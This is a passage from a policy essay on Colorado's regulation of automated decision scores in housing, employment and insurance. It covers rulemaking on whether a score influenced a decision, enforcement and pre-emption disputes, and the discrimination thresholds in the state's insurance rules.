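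California's test is clearer but easier to avoid. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a system falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The doctors who received care management scores might have met those conditions, yet they did little to correct the scores' bias.

The argument for prevention starts with how little an individual can see. The refused tenant sees her own score but not the ratio of 0.75, and she cannot learn that another model would have closed the gap. Many people will not appeal, and those who do may not know what to challenge. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the draft rules, argues that people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it.

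The cost argument is much stronger for small deployers than for developers. A developer can test a score once and give the results to thousands of customers, while each customer would have to pay for its own assessment. The legislature could have kept the developer's duty to test and relaxed the rest, but it removed both.

### Deciding when a score influenced a decision

The attorney general had to write rules for the new Act by January 1, 2027. After a draft in August, a revised draft in October and a public hearing, his office adopted the final rules on November 19, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026).

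One of the most contested rules concerns employees who see a score before deciding. Under the final text that Staney quotes, a score or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process. An employer can rebut this presumption with evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had, and whether they could disagree with the software.

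Business groups opposed the October draft's version of this presumption, which applied when the output was consistent with the decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that this version treated correlation as causation. A recruiter might reject a weak candidate for good reasons of her own, and the software's output might happen to match her decision.

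That can happen, but only the employer can show it, because a rejected candidate has no access to the recruiter's notes. Without a presumption, an employer could claim that its recruiters ignored the score, much as employers in New York City can decide for themselves that Local Law 144 does not cover their software. The presumption also leads only to notices, records and review, not to a finding of discrimination.

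Crenshaw had a better case on timing. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, but businesses got about six weeks. The attorney general's office offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but this policy does not bind it.

Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's own duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, if he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must usually give it 60 days to do so before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work in the fiscal year that includes the Act's first six months, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 extra full-time employees.

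### xAI's lawsuit and federal pre-emption

The court order in xAI's case may delay enforcement further. It covers the 2024 Act and any replacement passed in the same legislative session. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the order as barring the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. If the order still applies in January and the court has not ruled, he could not act against a landlord that ignores the new duties that month, even if xAI later loses. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended on October 8.

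The Trump administration wants to limit state AI laws more broadly. In December 2025 the president singled out Colorado's 2024 Act in Executive Order 14365 and told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. The administration objects that duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination push developers towards race- and sex-conscious decisions, the same argument it makes against disparate impact.

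An executive order cannot by itself override a state statute. That takes a valid federal law, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In late November 2026 Zweifel-Keegan was still telling companies to prepare for January 1.

The 2026 Act is harder to attack on these grounds. Levi and Ghaemmaghami suggest that its drafters left AI out of the definition so that opponents could not label it an AI law. They also write that the Act avoids mentioning discrimination, but this is true only of its new duties. Its section on liability refers to discrimination law repeatedly. Because the Act imposes no duty to prevent disparities, the administration's complaint about race-conscious decisions applies to very little in it.

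### Colorado's insurance rules

In 2021, Colorado passed a separate law for insurance, Senate Bill 21-169. It prohibits insurers from using outside data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Outside data includes credit scores, shopping habits and court records.

The insurance law defines unfair discrimination partly by outcome. An insurer may have to justify a practice that correlates with a protected class and leaves that class worse off. The disadvantage is unfair if it exceeds the practice's reasonable correlation with insurance costs. For example, if a variable raises one group's premiums by 12% but the group's expected losses are only 4% higher, the insurer has to justify the difference. The 2024 Act had no comparable benchmark, and it would be hard to write one that suited schools, landlords and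 employers.

The state's Division of Insurance put part of the law into effect through Regulation 10-1-1. The regulation requires insurers to:

- give the board and senior managers responsibility for the use of outside data and models
- keep an inventory of the data and models
- document how they test for unfair discrimination, what they find and what they do about it
- report regularly to the division

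The regulation first applied to life insurers, in November 2023. In October 2025 the division extended it to private car insurance and health benefit plans. It resembles bank guidance on model risk management, but it is binding and deals specifically with discrimination. It does not prescribe a particular statistical test.

The division proposed such a test for life insurance in September 2023. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, as Upstart's monitor did, and compare approval rates and premiums. It would have to investigate further if a minority group's approval rate differed from the white rate by a statistically significant amount and by at least 5 percentage points. For premiums, the threshold was a difference of 5%. The insurer would then test the outside data to find which items contributed to the gap.

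These thresholds can give a very different answer from the four-fifths rule.

| White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap | Adverse impact ratio | Investigate under the draft? | Passes the four-fifths rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 6 points | 0.93 | Yes, if significant | Yes |
| 10% | 6% | 4 points | 0.60 | No | No |

The draft suits life insurance, where insurers approve most applicants and the ratio of approval rates can be close to 1 even when refusal rates differ substantially. In the first row, insurers refuse cover to 16% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants. The same threshold would work badly for an employer that hires a very small share of its applicants. The division had not adopted the test by October 2025, so insurers under the regulation still had to choose their own.

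This is the main argument for sector-specific rules. A regulator that knows the business can choose a benchmark and a threshold that fit it, and insurers already have the claims records needed for the comparison. But such rules can take years to write, and they leave gaps. The 2026 Act treats insurers subject to the 2021 law as compliant in their insurance business. That law applies to home insurers, but the 2025 version of Regulation 10-1-1 does not cover home insurance. Someone refused home insurance may therefore have neither the Act's right to human review nor the protection of the regulation's governance rules. The Act allows the insurance commissioner to write rules on notices, which could fill part of this gap.

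A general law covers fields such as tenant screening even if no regulator has taken an interest in them. The drawback is that one rule may not suit every field. The legislature acknowledged in the 2026 Act that explanations may need to vary by field, and it let the attorney general write guidance for each. It could have taken the same approach to testing, by giving every developer a basic duty to test and letting regulators set more exact thresholds in fields where they have the data to do so.
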